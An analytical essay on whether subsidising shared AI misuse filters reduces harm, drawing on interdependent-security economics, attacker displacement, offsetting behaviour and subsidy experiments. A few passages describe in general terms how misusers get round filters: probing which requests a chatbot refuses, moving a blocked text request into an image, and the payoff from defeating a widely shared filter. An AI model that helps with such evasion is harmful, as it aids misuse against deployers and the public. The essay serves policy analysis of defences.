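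Some evidence from the outage also favours shared services. *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024), by the insurer Parametrix, found that companies with cloud-based systems recovered faster than those that relied on physical computers. However, both groups were recovering from a fault in a shared product, and many cloud systems ran Linux, which the update did not affect. The comparison is better evidence that crashed office computers are hard to repair than that vendors maintain software better than their customers do.

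The March incident at LiteLLM allows a closer comparison, because some customers let the vendor run or package the software and others installed it themselves. The vendor's versions were safer that time, but the October attack shows that one incident is weak evidence.

Counts of incidents can make shared services look worse than they are. The Financial Conduct Authority said that problems at outside suppliers were the leading cause of incidents firms reported to it between 2022 and 2023. This would be true even if the suppliers were very reliable, if firms bought most of their important services from them. A fair comparison needs failures per service, both for services that firms buy and for those they run themselves.

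A more basic difficulty is that prevented failures leave almost no trace, while large failures attract attention. When Falcon stops an attack on a hospital, outsiders see nothing they could count. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a paper on the outage, reports that when a successful attack forces a hospital to work without its normal systems, the disruption lasts more than 24 days on average and costs about $10 million. By comparison, the median outage in the patient-record connections that Tully and colleagues monitored on 19 July was about five hours.

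As a rough illustration, preventing 540 attacks at $10 million each, fewer than two for each of CrowdStrike's 298 Fortune 500 customers, would offset the $5.4 billion loss that Parametrix estimated. The outage data cannot show whether Falcon prevented that many, and attacks on other kinds of company may cost much more or less than attacks on hospitals.

The frequency of such outages is also hard to estimate. CrowdStrike told Congress that it had gone a decade without a similar incident. One outage in ten years is statistically compatible with an annual probability anywhere between about 0.3% and 45%. Even this wide range is misleading for shared tools in general. People study CrowdStrike because it failed, but an estimate for shared tools should also include vendors that had no such outage in the same decade.

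Everyday failures get little attention either. Parametrix monitors about 6,000 software and technology companies. On an ordinary workday, about 300 of them report an interruption, and 18% of those classify it as critical. On the day of the outage, 700 reported one, and 39% of those classified it as critical. Critical interruptions therefore rose from the usual 54 to about 270, and the increase was about as many as occur in four ordinary workdays. Software companies were among the least affected, and hospitals or airlines would show a much larger jump. Some of the ordinary interruptions must have begun in a shared service, since earlier outages had led more than 1,000 of these companies to report problems.

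## How attackers respond as a safeguard spreads

Attackers choose their targets, and their choices can change as a safeguard spreads. If only some deployers install a misuse filter, misusers may move to those without one (displacement). If many deployers install the same filter, a way around it becomes more valuable, and attackers may work harder to find one. Kunreuther and Heal's original model excludes both responses because it treats attack probabilities as fixed.

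### Displacement in the airline model

Heal and Kunreuther extended the model by dropping the assumption that the probabilities are fixed. In their version, terrorists look for weak security, so an airline without screening becomes more likely to load a bomb as more airlines screen. This gives it more reason to buy screening than it had with fixed probabilities.

As more airlines invest, fewer can let a bomb in, but each of those is more likely to do so. The total danger that airlines pass on to one another could therefore rise or fall. Heal and Kunreuther acknowledge that they can't determine the net effect from theory alone, and assume, "as seems generally reasonable", that the total falls. Under this assumption, their earlier results still hold and tipping becomes easier.

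In the ten-airline example, an airline with nine unprotected neighbours faces an expected loss of 95.7 from transferred bombs. If five of the nine start to screen and nothing else changes, the loss falls to 43.7. If the other four also become twice as dangerous, the loss is 86.0, and if they become three times as dangerous, it is 126.8. The assumption holds in this case as long as the danger from each remaining airline grows by a factor of less than about 2.2.

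Suppose terrorists make a fixed number of attempts, all against airlines without screening. If five of the ten airlines screen, each of the other five becomes twice as dangerous, so the assumption holds. But the assumption covers only bombs that come from other airlines. The chance of a bomb in an unprotected airline's own bags also doubles, from 20% to 40%, and the airline's total expected loss rises from 277 to 452. The airline would now pay up to 366 for screening, about twice as much as before. A funder would see adoption spread quickly, but the ten airlines together would be no safer than before anyone screened.

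### What car thieves did

Two studies of Lojack, a car anti-theft device, give very different answers about how many attacks move elsewhere as a safeguard spreads. Lojack is a radio transmitter hidden inside a car. If the car is stolen, the company turns on the transmitter and follows its signal. The car carries no sticker, so a thief cannot tell whether it has the device.

Lojack reached Massachusetts in 1986 and South Florida in 1988, and was in twelve American markets by the end of 1994. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ayres and Levitt (1997) studied how car theft changed where it became available. According to *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, theft rates fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Other factors may have contributed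 to those falls, but Ayres and Levitt found a sharp drop associated with Lojack.

Lojack is hidden, so a car with it was as likely to attract a thief as any other, and the drop in thefts benefited all car owners. Ayres and Levitt contrasted this with visible precautions such as deadbolts and barbed wire, which may shift crime to people who lack them. They estimated that Lojack buyers received less than 10% of its total benefit, and judged that insurers' discounts for installing it were far too small. The attackers' response to a hidden safeguard therefore strengthened the case for subsidizing it.

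In Mexico, thieves could easily predict which cars had the same device. Ford put Lojack into all new cars of certain models sold in certain states, and its dealers advertised which models had it. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) found that theft risk for these cars fell by 48%, but 18% of the reduction reappeared as thefts of the same models in states without Lojack. For every 100 thefts the protected cars would otherwise have suffered, there were 48 fewer, but about 9 more occurred in those other states.

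Gonzalez-Navarro's *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (2008), an earlier draft, describes the design. Ford introduced the device at different times across four states and 13 models. Buyers paid the same price throughout the country, so they had little reason to cross a state border for a protected car. Gonzalez-Navarro used insurers' reports of thefts between January 1999 and August 2005, covering 69 groups of models. He compared each model's thefts in each state with the number predicted from earlier trends. The data leave out uninsured cars and record where a dealer sold each car, not where its owner kept it.

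The draft reported a 55% fall in theft and concluded that thefts in neighbouring states had replaced most of the averted ones. Its displacement estimate counted all cars without Lojack, while the published estimate of 18% counts only the same models, which may explain part of the gap. The published estimate is better, but it may miss some displacement to other cars.

In the draft, thefts of other models in the protected states did not change detectably. The thieves apparently wanted particular cars or their parts, and travelled to get them. People who misuse AI may behave similarly. For example, someone who wants sexualised images will look for another image generator rather than the most accessible unfiltered chatbot.

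The table applies the Mexican figure to the ten airlines, five of which screen, on the assumption that displaced attacks are spread evenly over the unprotected airlines and are as likely to succeed there as before.

| Averted attacks that move | Expected loss of an airline without screening | Expected loss of an airline with screening | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone screens | 277 | – | 2,765 |
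| None | 235 | 54 | 1,447 |
| 18% | 275 | 64 | 1,696 |
| All | 452 | 106 | 2,789 |

Displacement of 18% removes about a fifth of the benefit, and the total still falls by 39%. Complete displacement leaves the total slightly higher than at the start, because fewer bombs are wasted on planes that another bomb would have destroyed.

Displacement adds much more to total expected loss if the displaced attacks do more damage at their new targets. If a share d of the averted attacks moves, and each does h times the harm it would have done at its original target, the total rises when d × h exceeds 1. With d at 18%, a displaced attack would have to do more than 5.6 times as much harm. That condition is hard to meet but not impossible, since a large deployer may close a scammer's account within days while a careless one may let the same person operate for months.

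Misuse filters probably resemble the Mexican programme more than the American one. Anyone can send a chatbot a few forbidden requests and see which it refuses, and suppliers such as ROOST name some of their users. A deployer could hide part of its protection by flagging suspicious accounts for later investigation instead of refusing their requests at once. If misusers could not tell which deployers did this, they would have reason to be careful everywhere. But the chatbot would answer some harmful requests in the meantime.

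### Moving to another method

Attackers can also stay with the same deployer and change their method. For instance, several categories of OpenAI's free filter cover only text, so if the filter blocks a written request, an attacker may try putting it in an image.

Nagaraj and Lee model an attacker who divides a fixed amount of effort between a channel the defender can monitor and one it cannot. More spending on detection makes the monitored channel less rewarding, so the attacker moves effort to the other. They conclude that detection increases the most dangerous kind of attack. In their numerical example, the share of effort in the unmonitored channel rises from 14% to almost 100%, and the harm done through it rises from 0.15 to 0.40.

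Nagaraj and Lee's own numbers support a milder conclusion. Detection lowers total harm through both channels from 1.08 to 0.40, because the attacker loses the easier route. In this example, detection does more harm than good only if a unit of harm through the unmonitored channel counts more than 3.7 times as much as a unit through the monitored one. They associate the unmonitored channel with irreversible harm, so a weight that high may sometimes be right, but it would be hard to defend for spam or small frauds.

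### When a filter becomes worth defeating

Displacement affects deployers without the filter, but wide adoption can also endanger those that use it. In this illustration, an attacker spends 3 looking for a way around the filter, succeeds half the time and then gains 1 from each adopter. The expected profit with m adopters is 0.5m − 3. With only one adopter, an attacker would spend 3 to gain an expected 0.5, so nobody tries.

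| Adopters of the shared filter | Attacker's expected profit | Adopters' combined expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 5 |

These figures hold if the adopters lose what the attacker gains, an attacker who would only break even stays away, and filters never fail by accident. Six deployers can share the filter safely. When a seventh joins, attacks become profitable and the combined expected loss rises from 0 to 3.5. The seventh deployer bears only 0.5 of this loss, so it will adopt the shared filter if a subsidy makes it more than 0.5 cheaper than the deployer's own filter. Such a subsidy raises both the combined expected loss and the chance of seven simultaneous failures, which goes from zero to 50%.

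A popular filter may also be harder to defeat, because its vendor has more money to improve it. Suppose each adopter's contribution raises the cost of an attack by k, so the attacker's profit is 0.5m − 3 − km. If k is at least 0.5, each new adopter adds at least as much to the cost of an attack as to the expected gain, so attacks are never profitable. If k is less than 0.5, the improvements only delay the point at which attacks become profitable. Attacks are profitable above 15 adopters if k is 0.3, and above 30 if it is 0.4.

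Constant returns are a generous assumption, since a vendor will usually fix the easiest weaknesses first. If the cost of an attack were 3 for one adopter and grew with the square root of the number of adopters, attacks would become profitable above 36 adopters. That threshold is much higher than six, but a successful free filter could pass it. The argument also requires the vendor's income to grow with adoption. If a foundation pays the vendor a fixed grant and deployers pay nothing, each new adopter makes the filter a better target without making it stronger.

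*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, by Majumdar and Chavan (2026), shows how much stronger the defence would have to become. A Stackelberg model is one in which one side commits itself and the other side responds. Here a defender chooses how fast it finds weaknesses before an attacker does, and how fast it repairs them after a successful attack. The attacker then decides how hard to search. It gives up if

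discovery rate × repair rate ≥ vr/c,

where v is the value of a working attack per unit of time, r is the attacker's rate of discovery per unit of effort and c is the cost of that effort.

If each adopter of a shared filter is worth the same to the attacker, v grows in proportion to the number of adopters. If that number doubles, the product of the two rates must also double to keep deterring attacks, which the vendor could achieve by making repairs twice as fast. If the vendor changes nothing, a filter that was just strong enough to deter attacks will have a 29% chance of being beaten before the vendor finds the weakness. With four times the original number of adopters, the chance is 50%.

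Attackers also differ in what they want. In Nagaraj and Lee's version of the threshold, an attacker chooses between one institution and a foundation model that K agents share. Let D be the extra cost of attacking the shared model, including the expected punishment. Let v now be the harm from attacking the single institution, M the harm per agent from attacking the shared model, and λ the value that the attacker places on a unit of harm. The shared model is the better target when

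K > (D/λ + v)/M.

λ is large for an attacker who cares mainly about causing harm, so the extra cost hardly matters. With Nagaraj and Lee's illustrative numbers, a criminal group that fears punishment prefers the shared model only when there are at least 36 agents, while a group that wants disruption prefers it when there are at least five. Most recorded attacks come from people who want money and choose smaller targets. A popular filter's record of few attacks is therefore weak evidence about the rare attacker who would try to defeat it everywhere at once.

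Nagaraj and Lee also let the probability of an attack rise with the number of agents sharing a model, since a larger group is a more valuable target. In their example, a fixed probability gives an average loss of 0.75 per agent in the worst 5% of cases, for any number of agents. When the probability rises with group size, this loss is lower for small groups and higher for large ones, increasing from 0.16 for a single agent to 1.15 per agent for a hundred or more.

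### Whether firms protect themselves too little or too much

Kunreuther and Heal argue that subsidies are justified because firms underinvest in protection. Their argument is weaker when attackers choose their targets, because a firm can then benefit from protection that only diverts attackers to someone else.

The simplest model in *Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik, 2015) has several defenders with one target each, and an attacker who strikes the least protected target. In an invented example, ten deployers each stand to lose 100 from a successful attack and can buy complete protection for 30. If all ten have the same incomplete protection, each can escape the attack by buying slightly more than the others. They keep buying more until all are fully protected, spending a combined 300 to prevent a single loss of 100.

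The deployers overinvest, but the attack fails and expected loss falls to zero. A subsidy for protection would be wasteful here but would not backfire. If it reached only nine of the ten deployers, the tenth would still pay 30 for its own protection, because otherwise it would certainly be attacked and lose 100.

Lou and colleagues then extend their model to let damage spread from one target to another. Protecting a target helps its neighbours by stopping damage from spreading, but hurts them by sending the attacker their way. When damage seldom spreads, defenders overinvest, and they do so more when control of the targets is divided among more of them. When damage spreads easily, a moderate number of separate defenders can underinvest badly, though a very large number may come close to the best outcome because the two opposite effects can roughly cancel out.

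*Network security and contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2016) compares random and deliberate attacks on the same kind of network. Each member chooses how likely it is to be immune to an infection, and its immunity also helps protect its neighbours. Under random attack, networks in which all members occupy equivalent positions always have too little protection. Each member also invests less in protection when the others invest more, as with vaccination. A deliberate attacker can see everyone's protection and tries to infect as many members as possible. A member that invests more therefore diverts the attack towards the others, which gives them a reason to invest more too. Networks of the same kind can then have too much protection or too little.

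*Protecting shared information in networks* (De Witte, Frasca and colleagues, 2019) reaches a similar result for organisations that hold one another's confidential information. Under deliberate attack, these organisations overinvest in security when they have few connections or seldom share information, and can underinvest when they depend on one another more heavily.

Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz (2012), in *Interdependent Defense Games*, stay closest to the original airline model. They add an attacker who chooses a target at the same time as the firms decide whether to invest, so the model determines the chance of an attack instead of assuming it. They aim to find the equilibria efficiently and don't compare them with the best outcome for society, so they don't conclude whether firms generally invest too much or too little. Their assumptions rule out the equilibrium in which every firm invests,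 which was stable for the two airlines. If every firm were certain to invest, an attack would use resources and gain nothing, so the attacker would stay away. Each firm could then save money by dropping its protection.

Nagaraj and Lee find that financial institutions underinvest. Each institution considers harm that spreads from it and later returns, but not harm that stays with others. In a simulated network of 200 firms, requiring the best level of prevention cut expected harm by 39%. Each firm's best choice is the same whatever the others do, so investment by some firms cannot tip others into investing. However, this part of their analysis keeps the rate of direct attacks fixed, so it leaves out displacement, which produces overinvestment in the other models.

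Majumdar and Chavan model a single defender, so they don't address underinvestment among firms. That defender may still invest too little to deter attacks if protection costs too much relative to its own loss. If a vendor whose filter is spreading counted all its adopters' losses, its reason to deter attacks would grow along with the attacker's prize, but if it bore only a fixed loss of reputation, it would at some point find deterrence too expensive.

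| Model | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lou and colleagues | Overinvestment with weak links, possible underinvestment with strong ones | Protection diverts attacks but also stops damage from spreading |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Either, under deliberate attack | The same two effects, depending on the network |
| De Witte and colleagues | Overinvestment with weak links, possible underinvestment with strong ones | Diversion matters more when organisations share little |
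| Chan and colleagues | No general verdict | They compute equilibria, not the social optimum |
| Nagaraj and Lee | Underinvestment | Firms ignore harm to others, and direct attacks do not move |
| Majumdar and Chavan | Not applicable to firms, but the defender may stop short of deterrence | A single defender weighs cost against its own loss |

AI deployers mostly run separate systems, so the links between them are probably weak. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, weak links would suggest overinvestment in safeguards and little need for subsidies. That result may not apply to misuse filters, because the model measures welfare as the sum of network members' payoffs, and people outside the network may bear most of the harm from misuse.

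Suppose a successful attack on one of the ten deployers also costs outsiders 400. Spending 300 on protection now prevents a loss of 500, and the deployers' efforts to avoid being the weakest target produce the right result without a subsidy. If instead the deployer loses only 20 and outsiders lose 480, no deployer will pay 30 for protection, even if it is certain to be the target. A subsidy of just over 10 each would then be enough to protect all ten, but every deployer would have to receive it, because the attacker needs only one unprotected deployer.

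## Whether a subsidised safeguard displaces other precautions

A deployer rarely relies on a misuse filter alone. The developer of the AI model has usually trained it to refuse some requests, and the deployer may employ reviewers, limit what users can do and suspend suspicious accounts. Kunreuther and Heal's model holds these other precautions fixed when a firm invests. If a free filter leads the deployer or developer to cut back on them, part of the filter's benefit is lost, and total risk can rise. Economists call this offsetting behaviour, and their usual example is a driver who goes faster because the car has seat belts.

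### When reduced care outweighs the filter

In this illustration, a deployer's own checks miss 10% of harmful requests. A free filter then blocks half of harmful requests, including half of those the deployer's checks miss. If the checks don't change, the share of harmful requests that gets through falls from 10% to 5%. But if the deployer relaxes its checks and they miss 25%, the share rises to 0.5 × 25% = 12.5%, a quarter more than before the filter.

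Let f be the share of harmful requests that the filter lets through, and let m₀ and m₁ be the shares that the deployer's own checks miss before and after it adopts the filter. Harm rises when f × m₁ is greater than m₀, or

m₁/m₀ > 1/f.

The left side is the factor by which reduced care raises risk, and the right side is the factor by which the filter lowers it. In the example, reduced care multiplies risk by 2.5, but the filter only halves it. The table shows how far the deployer's checks could weaken before the filter's benefit disappeared.

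| Share of harmful requests the filter blocks | Share the deployer's checks can miss before harm rises |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 100% |

Replacing a deployer's own checks with a subsidised filter can raise average harm only if the filter misses more harmful requests than those checks did. A filter that blocks 90% cannot raise it, because even alone it would miss no more than the deployer's checks did. The filter that blocks half of harmful requests cannot raise it either if the deployer's own checks miss more than half.

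The formula assumes that the filter is equally likely to catch requests that the deployer's checks would miss and requests that they would catch. Suppose instead that the deployer's checks catch 90 of 100 harmful requests, and the filter blocks 50 of those same 90. Ten get through with or without the filter. If the deployer then drops only the checks that the filter duplicates, ten still get through and the deployer saves money. If it instead weakens its checks so that they miss 15 more requests, spread evenly over the 90, the filter stops about eight of those 15 and about 17 requests get through in total. Cutting back can therefore be harmless, but only if the deployer knows which requests the filter blocks.

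### Why a sensible deployer might relax too far

A deployer that weighs the cost of its checks against its own losses has a reason to relax them when a subsidised safeguard leaves fewer harmful requests to catch. How far it relaxes them depends on how quickly the cost rises as the miss rate falls. Suppose the safeguard halves the number of harmful requests that reach the checks, which initially miss 10% of them. If each successive halving of the miss rate costs more than the last, harm still falls. For example, if the cost is inversely proportional to the miss rate, the deployer lets that rate rise to 14%, and harm falls by 29% instead of 50%. If every halving costs the same, the miss rate rises to 20% and harm does not change.

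Harm can rise when the deployer must either keep a precaution in full or drop it. Suppose the deployer would lose $1 million a year if every harmful request got through, and a review team costing $100,000 a year cuts the share that gets through from 25% to 10%. Without the filter, the team prevents $150,000 in losses, so the deployer keeps it. With the filter, the team prevents only $75,000, so the deployer dismisses it.

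| | Review team | Deployer's loss from misuse | Deployer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Free filter, team kept | $100,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Free filter, team dismissed | – | $125,000 | $125,000 |

The deployer is $75,000 better off even though its losses from misuse have risen. If outsiders lose four dollars for every dollar the deployer loses, their losses rise from $400,000 to $500,000. The deployer judged its own interest correctly but ignored the outsiders' losses.

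Overestimating the filter's performance would make matters worse. Suppose a deployer believes that the filter blocks 90% of harmful requests when it really blocks 50%. Under the inverse cost rule, the deployer lets its own miss rate rise to 32%. It expects the share of harmful requests getting through to fall to about 3%, but the true share is 16%, up from the original 10%. An accurate estimate can also become out of date, since attackers may later find a way around the filter while the deployer's staffing still reflects the filter's earlier performance.

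When deployers relax their own precautions, a failure of the shared filter also does more harm, even if average harm falls. Suppose the filter blocks 90% of harmful requests, and the share that each deployer's own safeguards miss rises from 10% to 25%. Average harm falls by three-quarters while the filter works. When it fails, 25% of harmful requests get through at every adopter, compared with 10% before any of them had the filter. If a very large loss is defined as any loss above the old combined level across all deployers, the subsidy has made such a loss possible where it wasn't before.

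### When the model's creator cuts back

Companies other than the deployer can also take fewer precautions. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a rule that applies only to deployers can lead the creator of the underlying model to invest so much less in safety that the finished product is less safe than it would have been without the rule.

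Their basic model has one creator and one deployer, which adapts the creator's model for a particular use. Events happen in this order:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the creator, the deployer or both.
2. The two companies agree how to share the revenue, with a fraction δ going to the creator.
3. The creator brings the model to a safety level β₀.
4. The deployer raises it to β₁, the safety of the finished product.
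5. The product earns revenue in proportion to its safety, at a rate r.

Either company can also withdraw, in which case both get nothing. The costs of safety rise with the square of what each company contributes, so their profits are

creator: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

deployer: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)².

Without regulation, the deployer adds (1 − δ)r/(2c₁) to whatever level of safety the creator provides. The creator therefore knows that cutting its own investment would make the finished product less safe by the same amount and reduce its revenue, so it invests δr/(2c₀).

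If r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies share revenue equally, each company contributes 0.25, the finished product has a safety level of 0.50, and each company earns 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the deployer's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, just below its current 0.50. If the creator invests nothing, the deployer has to supply all 0.49. Its profit would be only 0.0049, but it would still do better than by withdrawing. The creator would lose 0.005 in revenue because the product is slightly less safe, but would save the 0.0625 it now spends on safety. Its profit would rise to 0.245, so it stops investing, and the product's safety falls to 0.49.

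That fall is small, but a weaker rule can cause a larger one. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety to that minimum, so a rule just above 0.375 makes the product almost a quarter less safe. If the minimum is below 0.375, the creator earns more by investing as before, so the rule has no effect. A minimum of 0.50 or more cannot lower safety as long as both companies stay in the market.

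These figures are for fixed revenue shares. In Laufer and colleagues' own worked example, the companies hear the rule and then choose the shares that maximize their combined profit. The creator's share rises to almost 88% and the deployer's profit falls to zero. Each company contributes 0.245, which again brings the product to 0.49.

Laufer and colleagues proved that, if costs are quadratic and both companies receive part of the revenue, there is always a minimum safety level just below the unregulated level that backfires when it applies only to the deployer. The range of harmful minimums widens as the creator's share of revenue grows. They also solved 49,686 versions of a game in which companies invest in performance as well as safety, and again found that weak rules aimed mainly at the deployer could backfire.

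Rules for both companies can have the opposite effect. If the creator has to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product a level of 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875. Each benefits from the other's investment, but without a rule neither can rely on the other to invest.

### A model in which the effect disappears

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studied a similar supply chain and found that a safety minimum for deployers never lowers total investment in safety. In this model, one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms. The provider chooses how much to invest in safety training, which helps every firm, and then negotiates a fee with each one. Each firm then adds safety training that helps only itself, and finally decides how much to produce. Only the firms bear the direct cost of accidents.

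Let P be the provider's contribution to the safety of each firm's product, and let K be the total that a firm would choose if it had to supply everything itself. The firm then contributes

max(0, K − P),

so the total is whichever is larger, K or P. For example, if K is 100 and the provider's contribution rises from 20 to 60, each firm cuts its own from 80 to 40. The total remains 100. If the provider's contribution rises to 120, the firms stop investing and the total is 120. Extra safety from the provider can displace all of a firm's own investment, but never more than all of it.

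A minimum below K changes nothing, because the firms exceed it whatever the provider does. Setting the minimum above K raises the total without reducing the provider's investment. But a very strict minimum could make firms stop using the model or drive the provider out of the market.

Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their simplified costs and the lack of a direct model of competition and bargaining. Two differences seem to matter most, and either alone would remove the backfire in the example above.

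One difference between the two papers is how deployers respond when they receive a less safe model. In Laufer and colleagues' model, an unregulated deployer adds the same amount of safety whatever it receives, so the product is less safe if the creator cuts back. The rule forces the deployer to make up the shortfall, and the creator takes advantage by cutting back. Tsoy's firms aim for a fixed total, K, and already make up any shortfall, so a weak rule gives the provider no new opportunity to cut back.

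The other difference is when the companies agree on payment. In Laufer and colleagues' paper, the creator knows its share of revenue before it invests, so it can leave the work to the deployer and still collect that share. In Tsoy's, the provider negotiates its fees after it invests. If it has invested little, the firms face higher costs and will pay less for access.

To isolate the effect of timing, we can keep Laufer and colleagues' costs and revenue but have the creator invest first and then negotiate a fixed fee worth half of the deployer's surplus. Without a minimum safety rule, the creator contributes 0.25 to safety, the deployer adds 0.50, and the creator earns 0.1875. With a minimum of 0.70, a creator that invested nothing would earn only 0.105, because the deployer would spend so much to comply that little surplus would be left to share. The creator therefore continues to invest,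 and safety stays at 0.75.

Competition affects the size of K, but Tsoy's result does not depend on it. Neither paper fits its model to data on actual companies, so the choice between them depends on which assumptions suit a particular deployer. A startup that can add a few instructions to a model but cannot retrain it resembles Laufer and colleagues' deployer, because it contributes about the same amount whatever it receives. A bank that tests every product against an internal standard is closer to Tsoy's firms. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, so the reassuring result applies to ordinary accidents and is little guide to the chance of a very large loss.

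### From regulation to subsidies

Tsoy considers both legal minimums, which set what a deployer must achieve, and subsidies, which change what safety costs. If the firms are already investing, a subsidy for their safety training raises K and therefore the total, even if the provider responds by investing less. A subsidy for the provider's training neither raises nor lowers the total until the provider's contribution exceeds K. Until then, the money is wasted on safety that the firms would otherwise have bought themselves.

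Laufer and colleagues consider only regulation, but the same equations show which subsidies would act like a weak rule. The table shows three illustrative subsidies, using the earlier numbers and an equal split of revenue.

| Policy | Creator's contribution | Deployer's contribution | Safety of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Legal minimum of 0.49 for the deployer | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
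| Free filter that adds 0.10 to any product | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Payment of 0.06 to the deployer if its product reaches 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Free filter that brings any product up to 0.40 but adds nothing to a safer one | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

A filter that adds the same amount of safety to every product doesn't displace other precautions, because each company still gains as much as before from its own investment. A payment for reaching a safety target works like the legal minimum, because the deployer will make up any shortfall to earn it, so the creator can stop investing.

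The filter in the last row does the most damage. It duplicates the companies' own safety work, so both can stop spending on safety and still sell a product with a safety level of 0.40. That product is a fifth less safe than before, but each company earns 0.20, slightly more than the earlier 0.1875, so both would welcome the free filter.

Real filters probably fall between these two cases. A filter that detects requests the model was never trained to refuse adds protection the model lacks. One that repeats the model's own refusals, or learned from the same examples, gives the creator a reason to spend less on training. A funder could find out which kind it was paying for by collecting harmful requests that the model answers without the filter and testing how many of them the filter blocks.

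A subsidy can also benefit a company other than the one that receives it. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), which examines computing subsidies and does not cover safety, finds that these subsidies always raise the profits of the company that provides the foundation model, but raise the profits of the firms that build on it only under certain conditions.

### Subsidies and motives in the laboratory

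In the cases so far, companies cut back on other precautions to save money. Paying people to take a precaution may also change their reasons for taking it, so that they stop when the payment ends. Psychologists and economists call this crowding out. *Facilitating Pareto-Optimal Coordination by Subsidies in Deterministic and Stochastic Payoff Settings* (Gong, Heal, Kunreuther and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment, based on the airline model, that tested for this effect.

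The experiment put 288 people, most of them aged 18 to 25, into 48 groups of six. Each player started with 2,000 units of play money, worth $40, and had a one in five chance of receiving the value of their remaining units at the end. In every round, each player chose whether to pay 32 units for protection. An unprotected player had a 40% chance of causing their own loss of 100 units, and exposed each of the others to a 20% chance of the same loss. Not counting the price of protection, a player could lose at most 100 units in a round.

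With these numbers, protection is worth 40 to a player if all five others have it and exactly 32 if four do. If fewer than four do, it is worth less than its price. Universal protection and no protection are therefore both equilibria, as in the airline example.

In each subsidized round, the computer randomly chose two players in each group to pay 10 for protection instead of 32. At that price, protection is worth buying whatever the others do. But if only those two bought it, protection would be worth about 20 to each of the other four, less than the 32 they would pay, so in theory all four could still refuse. The subsidy could tip the group only by persuading some of these four that others among them would buy protection too.

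Some groups faced uncertain losses, as in the original model. In the others, each player always lost the average amount for the players' combination of choices. About half of the groups played 20 rounds with the subsidy, not knowing that a second part would follow, and then 20 without it. The other groups played in the opposite order.

The table compares groups that started with the subsidy to groups that started without it. A group counts as reaching the best outcome if, on average, at least five of its six players bought protection in the last five rounds. The count of groups in the draft's text is wrong for one condition, so these counts come from its tables of results for each group.

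| | Certain losses | Uncertain losses |
|---|---|---|
| Choices to protect, groups starting without the subsidy | 64% | 71% |
| Choices to protect, groups starting with the subsidy | 74% | 79% |
| The same groups after the subsidy ended | 68% | 79% |
| Best outcome, groups starting without the subsidy | 7 of 13 | 2 of 10 |
| Best outcome, groups starting with the subsidy | 5 of 13 | 6 of 12 |
| The same groups after the subsidy ended | 7 of 13 | 6 of 12 |

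The subsidy raised protection whether losses were certain or uncertain, and the players' combined payoffs were 7% higher even after subtracting its cost. After the subsidy ended, protection stayed just as common when losses were uncertain, but most of the gain disappeared when they were certain.

A survey after the game suggests why. When losses were certain, 43% of players thought the lower price was the only reason to choose protection, and that others would choose it only with a subsidy. When losses were uncertain, only 22% gave price as the only reason, while 78% regarded protection as the safer choice. People who want to be safe still have that reason after the subsidy ends, and they can expect others to have it too.

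Gong and colleagues conclude that a subsidy may be counterproductive when losses are certain because it crowds out other reasons to cooperate. Their group results support only the weaker claim that the subsidy had little lasting benefit. After it ended, seven of the 13 groups with certain losses reached the best outcome, and in four others no more than two players on average were still buying protection. The groups that had started without a subsidy split the same way, seven and four, so there is no sign that the subsidy left groups worse off than never having one. *The Role of Subsidies in a Social Network with Interconnected Risk*, a working paper from the same year on the same experiment, says only that the subsidy "might" crowd out other reasons.

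The evidence for a lasting benefit under uncertainty is also limited. No group played all 40 rounds without a subsidy, so some of the protection in the second half may have come from practice. With so few groups, a difference as large as two of ten versus six of twelve would arise by chance about 16% of the time.

Other experiments give funders some reason for caution. Gong and colleagues describe a 2007 field study by Meier in which a subsidy for charitable giving increased donations at first but reduced them overall. They also describe an experiment by Cachon and Camerer in which groups reached better outcomes when players had to pay to take part. Players apparently expected one another to avoid choices that would leave them with a loss after the fee. When a safeguard is free, adopters cannot infer one another's intentions in this way.

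The more encouraging half of Gong and colleagues' results is the more relevant one here, because AI misuse causes uncertain losses. But their experiment tests whether people keep buying protection after a subsidy ends. It cannot show whether people neglect other precautions while they receive the subsidy, because the players had only one precaution.

### Whether deployers relax in practice

Testing whether a free filter displaces a deployer's own checks would require measurements of those checks before and after adoption, which suppliers seldom publish. They are more likely to report savings, such as the 95% cut in safety-team costs that one organisation attributed to Coop. A saving that large could come from better software or from a decision to review less. The figure doesn't show which, because it measures spending rather than the share of harmful material that the team misses.

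In *Interdependent security experiments* (Shafran, 2010), students played a game like Gong and colleagues', with uncertain losses and groups of seven. Unprotected players were about nine percentage points more likely to buy protection in the next round if they had just suffered a loss. But contrary to the theory, players were no more likely to buy protection when the others' previous choices had made it the better option.

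If managers behave the same way, a filter that prevents incidents could also remove the reminders that persuade them to pay for other checks. They would then gradually take less care during years without incidents, although nobody had decided to replace the reviewers with the filter. This is an inference from students playing for a few dollars, and auditors and insurers may remind a company of the risk more effectively than its own last accident does.

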